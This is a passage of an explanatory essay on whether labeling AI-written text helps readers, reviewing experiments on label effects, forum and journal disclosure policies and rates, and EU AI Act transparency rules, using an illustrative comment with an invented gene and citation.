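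The study had only 69 participants, all of whom had used language models and knew the field. They rated research, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants judged people. The readers who weren't told the source had to guess it, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary readers.

In their written comments, those who were guessing the source looked for odd phrasing and other giveaways, while those who knew it were more likely to ask whether the abstract reported results and backed them with numbers. A label could therefore free readers to think about the content. Lay readers of the milk comment would benefit less, because they can't tell whether a casein receptor is plausible.

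### Belief in the claim

Labels seem to have a smaller effect on what people believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made readers less interested in learning more about the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it or their general worry about misinformation.

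Some participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. The label did less damage among these participants, though Wang and colleagues had expected it to do more. About half of them had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity. If so, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. They measured participants' opinions before and after reading.

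On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't just ignored it.

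Other experiments have found larger effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But judging an argument less persuasive doesn't necessarily mean resisting it. In another experiment in the review, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source was less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

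A reader of an AI-labeled comment about milk might similarly think less of the commenter but still believe its claim that giving up milk switches off lactase. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, and a label doesn't remove any of them.

The result from Gallegos and colleagues doesn't apply directly to fabrications, though. They had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who still believed the messages weren't making a mistake. They also described the model as an expert, which few platforms would do.

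### Longer notes and source-checking

A label could help without directly changing anyone's beliefs if it prompted readers to look things up. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* using short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Participants first read four articles with no disclosure. They then read eight more with either a one-line note about AI or a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that people had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

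| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed note lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Readers who saw either kind of note checked sources more, although the increase wasn't statistically significant for every type of article.

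These figures come from only 34 people, with fewer than 20 seeing each kind of note. The researchers recruited 40 but excluded six who hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though they were told to read it. Since some people missed the note even in a laboratory, many will presumably miss one on a blog.

Another problem is that the articles without disclosure always came first. Participants believed they had a limited number of tokens for revealing sources, so some may have saved them for later. Eight said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. Some of the extra checking may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Twenty-two participants gave interest in the topic as a reason for checking, and 19 gave trust.

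Checking was also very easy, because one click revealed the original article's headline and outlet. Checking the milk comment takes much longer, and a reader wouldn't learn from a label that HGNC exists.

Oddly, the detailed note did worse, even though it said that humans had reviewed the article. According to the researchers, earlier work by Altay and Gilardi suggested that people distrust headlines with AI labels because they assume no human was involved. Perhaps a full paragraph makes the AI's role more prominent, or readers discount a publisher's praise of its own "commitment to transparency". Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version. Most of those who preferred one line wanted a way to open a fuller explanation, which a blog could easily provide.

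### What happens to text without a label

Labeling some texts can also change how people read the rest. The best test of this, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw accurate labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

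| Post | Effect of having labels on the platform |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

The intended benefit was small. Participants rejected false claims with AI images about 85% of the time with labels and 82% of the time without them. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

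Warnings about disputed content have a similar side effect, called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the finding that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain the labeling policy. Nobody seems to have shown this effect for AI labels on written science commentary, but it probably occurs there too.

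If they aren't, fabrications that escape the label would benefit most. Suppose a blog's detector labels five pasted comments but misses a sixth, because the poster used a model it doesn't recognize or paraphrased the chatbot's answer. If the sixth comment mentions LACTR7, readers may believe the gene exists more readily than they would on a blog without labels.

A label could instead warn about the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), an overview of research on labels, distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin barely changed people's willingness to engage with a post, and warnings reduced sharing more. On a blog, such a warning might read "HGNC lists no human gene called LACTR7". A program could add it, and readers would know exactly what to doubt. But comments that passed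 the check might look more reliable than they are, since a comment can misapply a real code.

### Suspicion without labels

Readers can also suspect AI on their own. In a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read Airbnb profiles written by people, some of which the researchers attributed to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect.

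In a comment thread, some people write their own comments and others paste in a chatbot's, so an AI label singles out the commenter. The label might do much less harm if nearly everyone used AI, but according to the University of Arizona's account of Schilke and Reimann's work, it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads.

In mixed settings, readers also accuse people of using AI when their work carries no label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and classed 38 (4.4%) as expressing suspicion of AI authorship. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. The sample consisted of prominent low-star reviews, so it doesn't show how many readers have such suspicions.

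Some of the accusations rested on good evidence. A reviewer of an herb guide complained that its author didn't exist and that some photographs showed the wrong plants. Other reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Two accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that the study could sort by type of evidence, seven cited none.

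The study therefore distinguishes isolated suspicion from cases where several reviewers of the same book cite concrete evidence. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and for four of those, reviewers cited production evidence such as AI-generated images or an untraceable author. A blogger could apply the same test to a comment thread. Finding that a journal cited in a comment doesn't exist is a good reason to delete the comment, even if a person wrote it, but thinking it sounds like ChatGPT is a poor reason.

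### Hank Green

In August 2026, some viewers similarly suspected Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, of reading an AI-generated script. Green helped create the channels *SciShow* and *Crash Course*. Cobb (2026) recounts in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that Green said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use, in a video about human language.

Green denied reading from a script and said the phrase was his own, but he admitted he had come to rely too much on ChatGPT for research. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m mortified’* that Green apologized and decided to pause making videos. According to Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*, Green later called his relationship with the tool "not healthy" and said he planned to make videos more slowly.

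If Green's account is right, the viewers were wrong about the phrase but right that AI had a part in his work, and that part was larger than they knew. The case is therefore a poor argument for judging authorship by style. Daphne Ippolito, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher whom Randolph interviewed, has noticed that people who write with AI a lot begin to talk like it. Someone can therefore use a chatbot's phrases sincerely, and listeners can't tell whether a model wrote the words or the speaker has picked up the habit of using them.

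A label for AI-written text wouldn't have settled the matter either, because Green said he used the model for research, and a detector examines only the wording. A detailed disclosure would have been a better fit, but he might have had trouble writing one, since he told fans on Reddit that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". LessWrong's moderators had noticed much the same difficulty in people who were sure they stood by their text.

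The audience's complaint was about their relationship with Green, and Randolph's report mentions no factual error in his videos. Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS series *Be Smart*, told Randolph that people come to science communicators for someone they trust to interpret things that are hard to understand, and that this trust is "our currency". By Hardwig's argument, viewers who can't check the biology themselves would reasonably want to know if a chatbot did some of the presenter's work. They would still need to know whether Green checked its output.

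### Is lower trust a loss or a correction?

A label that lowers readers' trust in an author can make their opinion of that author more accurate. Readers who thought the milk commenter knew genetics trusted that person too much, and a label would help correct that. The same label on the biochemist's comment would mislead anyone who concluded that she knew less about lactase than she does.

How much a reader should adjust their belief in a labeled claim depends on how often AI-written claims are false, which varies greatly with the model and whether it looked anything up. A reader who lowers their belief in every labeled comment by the same amount will therefore trust some too much and others too little.

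A general fall in trust is harder to defend, because someone who believes less of everything avoids some false claims but also rejects more true ones. The useful question is whether readers get better at telling the two apart. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a standard formula from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share to a position on the bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

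The average score for telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a reader with no leaning toward belief or doubt, 0.47 means believing about 59% of true claims and 41% of false ones, and 0.41 means believing about 58% and 42%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, and the study used images. On this evidence, labels did not help people judge claims and may have made them slightly worse at it.

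Some general loss of trust is still justified, because polished prose and exact codes no longer show that a writer did any work. Better evidence includes links that lead where the writer says they do, a history of accurate comments, and sensible answers to questions. But readers who distrust polish itself will make the same mistake as the reviewer who accused a 2018 book, and a geneticist who correctly explains that rs4988235 lies in MCM6 could lose readers for writing clearly.

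## Whether writers disclose when asked

Writers who admit to using AI can expect readers to trust them a little less, and those who don't admit it often go undetected, so disclosure rules are not enough by themselves. Several forums have tried such rules, and their moderators have described the results candidly but seldom with figures. Journals and newspapers have figures, but their writers mostly sign their names and answer to editors, so those rates may well overstate how often blog commenters would disclose.

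### LessWrong's two rules

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025), the site's first rule on AI-written text, mainly required writers to put in work. Established users could post text written with a model's help if they had added significant value and would vouch for all of it. The guideline was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Newcomers couldn't use AI-written text at all. Established users who only wanted to share a chatbot's answer could put it in a labeled section that was collapsed by default.

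The constructed milk comment has about 75 words, so under the time guideline its poster would have to spend a minute and a half on it. Verifying everything in it, as also demanded, would take closer to ten minutes. Moderators can't see how long a poster spent or what they looked up, but they can see style, so in practice the ban on AI style became the main rule. LessWrong's moderators later described the result as "a de-facto ban on LLM use", which they had enforced mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

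The rule that replaced it in March 2026 lets established users include model text if they put it in a marked block with a header naming the model. To enforce this, the site now runs their posts through the same automatic check as newcomers' posts and rejects any that score above a threshold on its detector. The moderators lowered the threshold at the same time.

Readers complained that they couldn't see the blocks marking AI-written text. The main visual difference was a change of font, and one user at first thought that only the paragraph bearing the model's name came from the model. The moderator who championed the design had kept it unobtrusive to signal that good writing could include things a model wrote. Even so, one established author expected to read a block as "high probability of slop". It seems hard to satisfy both the moderator and the readers who complained, because a mark faint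 enough not to put readers off is also easy to miss.

Writers complained that the blocks didn't fit the way they worked. One objected that good writing done jointly with a model almost never divides neatly into human blocks and AI blocks. A moderator agreed that the feature didn't match reality very well, but worried that finer categories would be harder for everybody to understand.

The author who dictates drafts to Gemini had thought the rule covered four of their popular posts, and said they would have either broken it or published on a personal blog. This is only one person, but they have a good reputation and no apparent wish to deceive, and they told the moderators this openly. A moderator then pointed out that all four posts scored zero on the site's detector and guessed that they needed no block. So although the rule asks writers to mark their own text, it had come to depend on software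 in doubtful cases.

Another user proposed marking the human-written passages instead, since stigma discourages people from reporting AI use and a "human-written" mark feels less like a punishment. Writers would probably be more willing to apply such a mark, but so would people who paste in a chatbot's answer and want it to pass as their own.

### The EA Forum drops self-disclosure

The EA Forum first asked authors to put a note at the top of any post that a model had largely written. Its moderators admitted they wanted to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome. Some users objected to putting the note at the top, arguing that a good first sentence is valuable and that readers soon tire of skipping notes about copy-editing. One user thought the default warning box was scaring people into disclosing every use of AI, including uses the policy didn't cover.

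Careful authors disclosed too much and careless ones too little, so the notes were least informative where readers most needed them. The moderators could tell because they were already running Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a note. They found it "remarkably accurate" but gave no figures.

On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped the requirement and began showing readers the result of the scan. A post is now labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or gets no label. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label, which should also prevent some human authors' posts from being falsely labelled. Older posts are exempt.

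Authors can save a draft and wait a few seconds to see their label before they publish. If they disagree with it, they can write to the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The preview is fair to authors the detector has wrongly flagged, but it also lets people reword a pasted answer until the label disappears.

The EA Forum asks people to disclose when AI wrote their comments or "quick takes" (short posts), but it doesn't label them itself. The milk comment would therefore appear there unlabeled unless the poster chose to disclose it.

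### Sites that ban AI-written text

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, an unwritten rule against generated comments stopped being enough. In 2025 its moderator dang wrote that the site had never allowed them but was reluctant to say so in its guidelines, partly because the community was handling the problem well. The site's *Guidelines* now explicitly ban "generated comments or AI-edited comments". Read literally, the ban on AI editing means that the biochemist in São Paulo couldn't have a model correct her grammar.

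Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-written answers in 2022. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, the site explained on its help page that users expect people to write the answers, that AI can't reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. The company behind the site has since experimented with its own AI-written answers, hoping to leave fewer questions unanswered.

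*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT, to separate the ban's effect from changes happening everywhere. It found that Stack Overflow users began to write their answers differently after the ban. A written rule can therefore change what people post, but the change in wording could come from people who gave up ChatGPT or from people who got better at disguising it.

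Wikipedia banned AI-written articles in stages. Its earlier guideline only stopped editors from generating new articles from scratch with a language model. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors extended the ban to existing articles in March 2026, after a discussion in which more than 40 editors took part and support was overwhelming. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that editors were overwhelmed by reports about language models. Wikipedia also bars generative AI from talk pages, where editors discuss articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by the nonprofit Wiki Education.

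Wikipedia's guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, still lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. It says that style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like a model, and that editors should look at whether the text follows the site's content policies and at the person's other recent edits. This approach suits Wikipedia because its articles are supposed to cite sources, so an editor can judge a suspicious paragraph by opening its references. Wiki Education similarly spot-checks newcomers' citations in its own programs to make sure they are real.

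Medium tries to encourage disclosure by limiting the distribution and earnings of posts that don't disclose that they are AI-written, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026). This could work on writers who want an audience or an income, but someone who leaves a single comment has no audience or income to lose.

### What happened on science forums

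ScienceForums.net, a British site where amateurs and scientists discuss research, has one of the strictest rules on marking AI content. Its *Guidelines* treat unmarked AI content as plagiarism and bad faith. Members may post marked content only in Speculations, the section for personal theories, and may not use it to support an argument. The moderators strongly encourage members to link their citations, and a fabricated citation by itself counts as bad faith.

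The milk comment would break this rule in several ways, most of them hard to prove. Readers can't show for certain that a model wrote the comment, but they can search for Oyelaran-Marsh et al. and find that the paper doesn't exist.

The rule soon led to a stream of accusations. The moderator swansont (2024) announced it in *AI/LLM policy discussion*, with a reminder that calling someone a bot was off-topic and that members should ask for a link instead. A month later swansont warned that accusations would go in the trash. A year after the announcement, members were still making them, mostly without evidence, and swansont compared this to mocking somebody's accent.

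That complaint was based on a misunderstanding. A member had asked whether they could use AI to rephrase their posts, and another had replied kindly that they should write in their own voice. swansont mistook the reply for an accusation and apologized a few months later. In the thread, no moderator answered the member who had asked openly about their AI use.

The rule didn't keep out homemade theories either. In a later thread, *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, Eise complained about members who rely heavily on chatbots to support their theories, and proposed a stricter rule. Members could use a chatbot to find a source, but they would have to cite the source and never the chatbot. This would make claims easier to check, though people who join believing they have disproved established physics may not read the rules before posting.

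*AI generated posts, fake identities and fake journals and references* (Larsson, 2025) is an account by the administrator of CFD Online, a forum for engineers who simulate the flow of air and liquids. Larsson described people with no background in the subject who used AI to hold advanced discussions with senior members. Some had false academic email addresses and profiles and cited their own papers in journals they controlled, so a reader who checked a reference might find a real web page with a paper that looked real.

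Larsson's proposed rules prohibit false credentials, invented journals, and AI-made graphs without the underlying data. They contain little about who wrote the words, and he considers AI help with writing a post "perfectly okay". One member replied that prohibitions had never worked and suggested giving the bots their own section. Larsson pointed out that without any blocking, 95% of the posts on the forum would be spam. He agreed that bots would ignore the rules, and asked how anyone would keep them in their section.

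His answer suggests a more modest purpose for such rules. Honest members can learn from them what is acceptable, and moderators have a reason to delete posts that break them, even if the rules won't persuade a dishonest poster to confess.

A forum can also ask about AI use on the posting form. EngineerZone's *AI-Generated Content Disclosure Required* requires members to indicate whether a new question or discussion includes AI-generated material. The page is confusing about replies, since it tells members to tick a box if AI contributed, then says replies don't need disclosure. As on the EA Forum, the rule is weakest for comments like the one about milk.

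### How often authors disclose

None of these forums has published a disclosure rate. The best substitutes come from conferences, journals and newspapers, where the share varies enormously.

| Texts | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference | 64% |
| Papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology | 40% |
| Engineering articles published by Elsevier, 2025 | 7.0% |
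| The same, MDPI | 2.2% |
| The same, IEEE and Wiley | 1.4% each |
| The same, American Chemical Society and Royal Society of Chemistry | None found |
| American newspaper articles that Pangram flagged, summer 2025 | 3.5% by the author, 6% by the publisher |

Of these percentages, only the newspaper figures approximate a compliance rate, because they measure disclosure among texts that probably involved AI. The others measure disclosure among all papers, including those whose authors didn't use AI. If authors used AI for the text of 10% of a publisher's papers, a 7% disclosure rate would mean that 70% of those papers disclosed it.

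Much of the variation in disclosure depends on whether writers are asked. The engineering figures come from *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which searched articles for statements of AI use and read each match to confirm it. Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration about generative AI, published 79 of the 98 articles with a statement. The study concludes that its figures largely reflect where authors are asked to declare AI use. It also calls them a lower bound, since the search would have missed unusually worded statements.

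*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) is the source of the conference figures and found them moderately high given that neither conference strictly enforced its policy. ICLR authors wrote a statement in their own words, and EMNLP authors filled in a checklist. A blog could easily copy the checklist by putting a question about AI use beside the comment box.

People who are required to write a disclosure may not write an informative one. The same statement appeared in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. It was thorough and promised that the authors took full responsibility for everything the model had polished, but it can't have described 95 different projects accurately. Those papers made up under 1% of the disclosures, so most authors wrote or adapted their own. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail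 that participants in the same study considered least necessary.

Disclosures and detectors also identify different papers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that requires disclosure. By March 2025, a detector flagged 11.2% of its publications, but only a small number acknowledged AI use. Some flags were probably wrong, since the detector had also flagged up to 2.2% of papers in the months before chatbots became popular, but errors at that rate are far too few to explain the gap.

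The detector flagged only 40% of the papers that did disclose AI use. Their authors may have used a model too lightly to reach the study's threshold of 10% of the text, or the detector may have missed the AI-written text. Either way, a journal that relied only on the detector would not have known about the AI use in most of these papers.

Requiring disclosure doesn't seem to have discouraged AI use either. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), which included a search of 164,000 full papers for declarations, concluded that journals' policies had not curbed the rise in AI use.

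Newspapers had the worst disclosure record. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, researchers read 200 flagged articles and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed using AI. Flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain hallucinated claims. Opinion pieces in three national papers were 6.4 times as likely as those papers' news articles to contain AI-written text. Many of the flagged opinion pieces carried the name of a prominent public figure, which suggests that having a reputation to protect doesn't ensure disclosure.

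### Readers want disclosure more than writers do

Some writers stay silent because they don't think there is anything to disclose. To measure this, Fang and colleagues asked 727 American adults to each imagine one situation as either the reader or the writer of a text produced with AI, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a casual blog post. Each situation specified how much the writer had steered the AI, how much effort they had put in, how directly they had used its output, and whether they could have managed without it. Participants then said whether disclosure was necessary.

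Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying they wanted a disclosure. If 80% of readers wanted one in some situation, about 45% of writers would.

The headline figure describes the statistical model's baseline case, in which the writer gave the AI little direction. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI toward it, readers thought disclosure less necessary and writers thought it somewhat more necessary. With everything else at baseline, writers' odds of thinking it necessary were then only about 5% lower than readers'. People who let a chatbot decide what to say, as in the milk comment, may therefore be the least inclined to mention it, although that is when readers most want to know.

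Pasting in the AI's words with few changes multiplied the odds that participants wanted disclosure by about two and a half. They also wanted it more when the writer couldn't have produced anything similar alone. Effort made no detectable difference, so LessWrong's standard of a minute for every 50 words measures something that readers in this study didn't seem to care about, at least when deciding what they should be told. The purpose of the text didn't matter either, which is a little surprising, since one might expect people to be stricter about a tutorial than a story.

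These were opinions about imagined situations, and nobody's own reputation was at risk. Real writers may disclose less than they think they should. Fang and colleagues mention earlier research in which people were less likely to credit an AI than a human helper for the same kind of contribution. They also cite a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 94% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Very few of the flagged newspaper articles included such a disclosure.

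### What a missing label tells a reader

When few writers disclose AI use, a missing label is very weak evidence that a person wrote the post. Suppose 30 of a forum's 100 posts are AI-written. If 20% of those 30 are labeled, 24 of the 94 unlabeled posts (about 26%) are AI-written. If 90% are labeled, 3 of the 73 unlabeled posts (about 4%) are AI-written.

In general, if p is the share of posts that are AI-written and d is the share of those that carry a label, the AI-written share of the unlabeled posts is

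p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

as long as no human-written posts get a label by mistake.

| AI-written share of all posts | 20% of them labeled | 50% labeled | 90% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

On the forum where 30 of the 100 posts are AI-written, about 59% of those 30 would need a label to lower the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-written from 30% to 15%. Newspapers disclose AI use far less often. About 9% of American newspaper articles are at least partly AI-written, and if 3.5% of those carry a disclosure, the AI-written share of the remaining articles is 8.7%. The absence of a disclosure therefore gives a reader almost no additional reason to think that a person wrote the article.

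The calculation treats all AI-written posts alike, but people who disclose are probably more careful than people who don't. Suppose 15 of those 30 posts came from people who checked every fact and 15 from people who pasted in an answer unread, and that 5 of the unread answers contain an invented gene or reference. If 6 of the careful posters, and no one else, add a label, all 5 posts with fabrications are unlabeled. A reader who skipped every labeled post would miss 6 accurate posts and avoid no errors.

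The numbers are invented, but the EA Forum's experience with self-disclosure suggests the same conclusion. A forum that relies on voluntary notes should at least not tell readers that unlabeled posts are human-written.

### What a disclosure could say

A writer can disclose that AI was involved, which passages it wrote, or which facts a named person checked and how. Most rules call for only the first, which is the easiest to supply and the least useful. In engineering journals, the standard sentence names a tool and a purpose, such as improving readability. That sentence would be true of a geneticist who had ChatGPT shorten a paragraph, but many posters would think it also covered using a chatbot to identify the gene they were writing about.

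LessWrong's blocks show which passages a model wrote. Bloggers can disclose similar information in one standing policy, as Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, has done. He tells readers that he wrote anything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I", and that he uses models to proofread. He lets a model draft documentation for his software, but he removes sentences that give a reason for a design choice, because the model made the reason up.

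Willison's policy ensures that the opinions on his blog are his own, which is what readers most need from an opinion blog. It would help less with the milk comment, which contains no opinion beyond "Great post!" and never uses the word "I". Readers of science commentary also need to know where the facts came from.

The table applies each kind of disclosure to the milk comment, supposing that the poster is honest.

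| What the disclosure covers | A possible note | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI was used | "I used ChatGPT to help with this comment." | Whether it fixed the spelling or supplied the gene |
| Which passages AI wrote | "ChatGPT wrote everything after 'Great post!'" | Whether any of it is true |
| Which facts a person checked, and how | "ChatGPT wrote this. I looked up rs4988235 at NCBI, and it's in MCM6. HGNC has no gene called LACTR7. I couldn't find the paper." | Hardly anything, since the note refutes the comment |

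Nobody would post the comment with the last note attached, because a poster who looked up LACTR7 to write the note would then correct the comment or give up on it. The main benefit of such a disclosure might come before anyone reads it. A poster who checked only rs4988235 could still post, but would have to admit in the note that nobody had checked the gene or the citation, so readers would know what to check first.

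A note about checking would also be fairer to the biochemist in São Paulo. If she had Claude translate a correct comment, she could write more than "AI was used", such as "Claude translated this from my Portuguese. I checked the variant's location at NCBI today, and the effect on LCT is described on UCSC's lactase page." If she signs her name, or a pseudonym with a history on the site, readers learn that someone who knows the subject stands behind the claim, and they learn where to confirm it.

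A blog could ask writers to give a reference for each claim and say in ordinary words what kind of evidence supports it. Biologists already do something similar in the Gene Ontology, where a curator who records that a protein digests milk sugar must include a reference and a code for the kind of evidence.

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* contains a partial disclosure. Its researchers declare "extensive use of AI tools", list what they used the tools for, including the search for other people's disclosures, and explain that they kept each text short enough for the model to process in full. These details let readers judge whether the method was sensible, which they couldn't do if the paper said only that AI had helped.

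People could lie in a note about checking as easily as in any other disclosure. But a false claim to have found LACTR7 in HGNC's list would take a minute to expose, whereas nobody can easily disprove "I substantially edited this". The note would also be harder to copy from one comment to the next because it has to mention particular facts. The same paragraph about responsibility could appear in 95 papers, which wouldn't be possible with a paragraph about where the writers looked up rs4988235.

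The drawback is the work. The note about the milk comment takes ten minutes to write honestly and would be about a third as long as the comment. Many people would skip it, and a blogger who insisted on it might get fewer comments, including fewer good ones. It would make more sense to ask only about the details that models most often get wrong, such as codes, statistics, obscure genes and references, and to ask everyone, so that nobody has to decide whether they used enough AI to count.

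No study seems to have tested this kind of disclosure in science commentary. Readers might ignore disclosure notes, or trust a comment too much because it has one. In at least one small experiment with news, detailed notes about AI lowered trust. A science blog could test the effect by asking commenters for their sources and checks on a random half of its posts, then counting the false details in the comments on each half.

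## What the law requires

The European Union and China now legally require some disclosures of AI-written text. The EU exempts people who post in a purely personal capacity, but China doesn't. The United States has hardly any rules on labeling such text.

### Watermarks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, and deployers, the people and organizations that use those systems professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a paid newsletter is a deployer. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell readers that certain texts were written by AI.

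Several companies have begun to watermark text because of the first duty. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply. It calls for a watermark in any ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The constructed milk comment has perhaps 120 tokens, so a company could follow the code and leave it unmarked. The threshold is partly about quality. Bontcheva said that watermarking makes only very short texts worse, and that the drafters had discussed the figure with the main providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

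Some companies mark more text than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, watermarks Claude's translations. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) notes that the final official guidance treats machine translation as standard editing, which needs no mark.

Providers also have to make their marks detectable, but the official documents differ on who should be able to detect them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that people who may be exposed to the content should have a means of detecting it. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified expert users, because watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts. A blogger who wants to test a suspicious comment is exposed to the content but probably isn't a verified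 expert, so a company could refuse them access to its detector.

Releasing an AI system as open source doesn't exempt its provider from the duty to mark the system's output. But the duty applies to complete AI systems. The Commission only encourages companies that publish a model on its own to build marking into it, so text from a downloaded model may carry no watermark.

### Labels for readers

The deployer's duty, which is closer to what people usually mean by labeling, applies to AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of strangers can read it, even if they have to subscribe. Matters of public interest include public health and any scientific development that the public may debate.

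One of the Commission's examples is a lifestyle website's article on how different diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. A newsletter telling readers that giving up milk switches off lactase would probably count too. A piece on how lactase persistence evolved is less certain to count, since few people would call it a matter of public debate.

The label has to be visible without a click. Under the code, it consists mainly of the capital letters "AI", placed for example above the text or near the headline. The code also lets a publisher label only the passages a model wrote. The Commission says a notice in the terms of use isn't enough, because people often don't read them. A general AI policy on another page of a blog would probably fail for the same reason.

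A label with the required letters in the required place satisfies Article 50(4) even if the text is false. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label informs people of a text's artificial origin and isn't meant as a guide to whether they should trust it. A newsletter could describe LACTR7 in detail under a large "AI" icon and still comply.

### Checking the text instead of labeling it

Publishers don't need the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Article 50* page quotes both conditions from the Act.

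The Commission interprets the first condition strictly. A reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, and must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, and neither does having a second AI system review the first one's work. If someone lets a model rewrite the text after a human has approved it, the exception no longer applies. Two of the Commission's examples are close to science commentary:

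- A research center's blog qualifies if colleagues have peer-reviewed the AI-altered text and the center takes editorial responsibility.
- A self-published, AI-written book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed doesn't qualify, and needs a label.

The exception is close to Krumholz's position at JACC but more permissive, because Krumholz would still want to know if a model had supplied the science. Under the EU rule, a geneticist could have a chatbot write an entire article about lactase, confirm every claim herself, and publish it under her own responsibility without disclosing the use of AI, though TsviBT would presumably still object.

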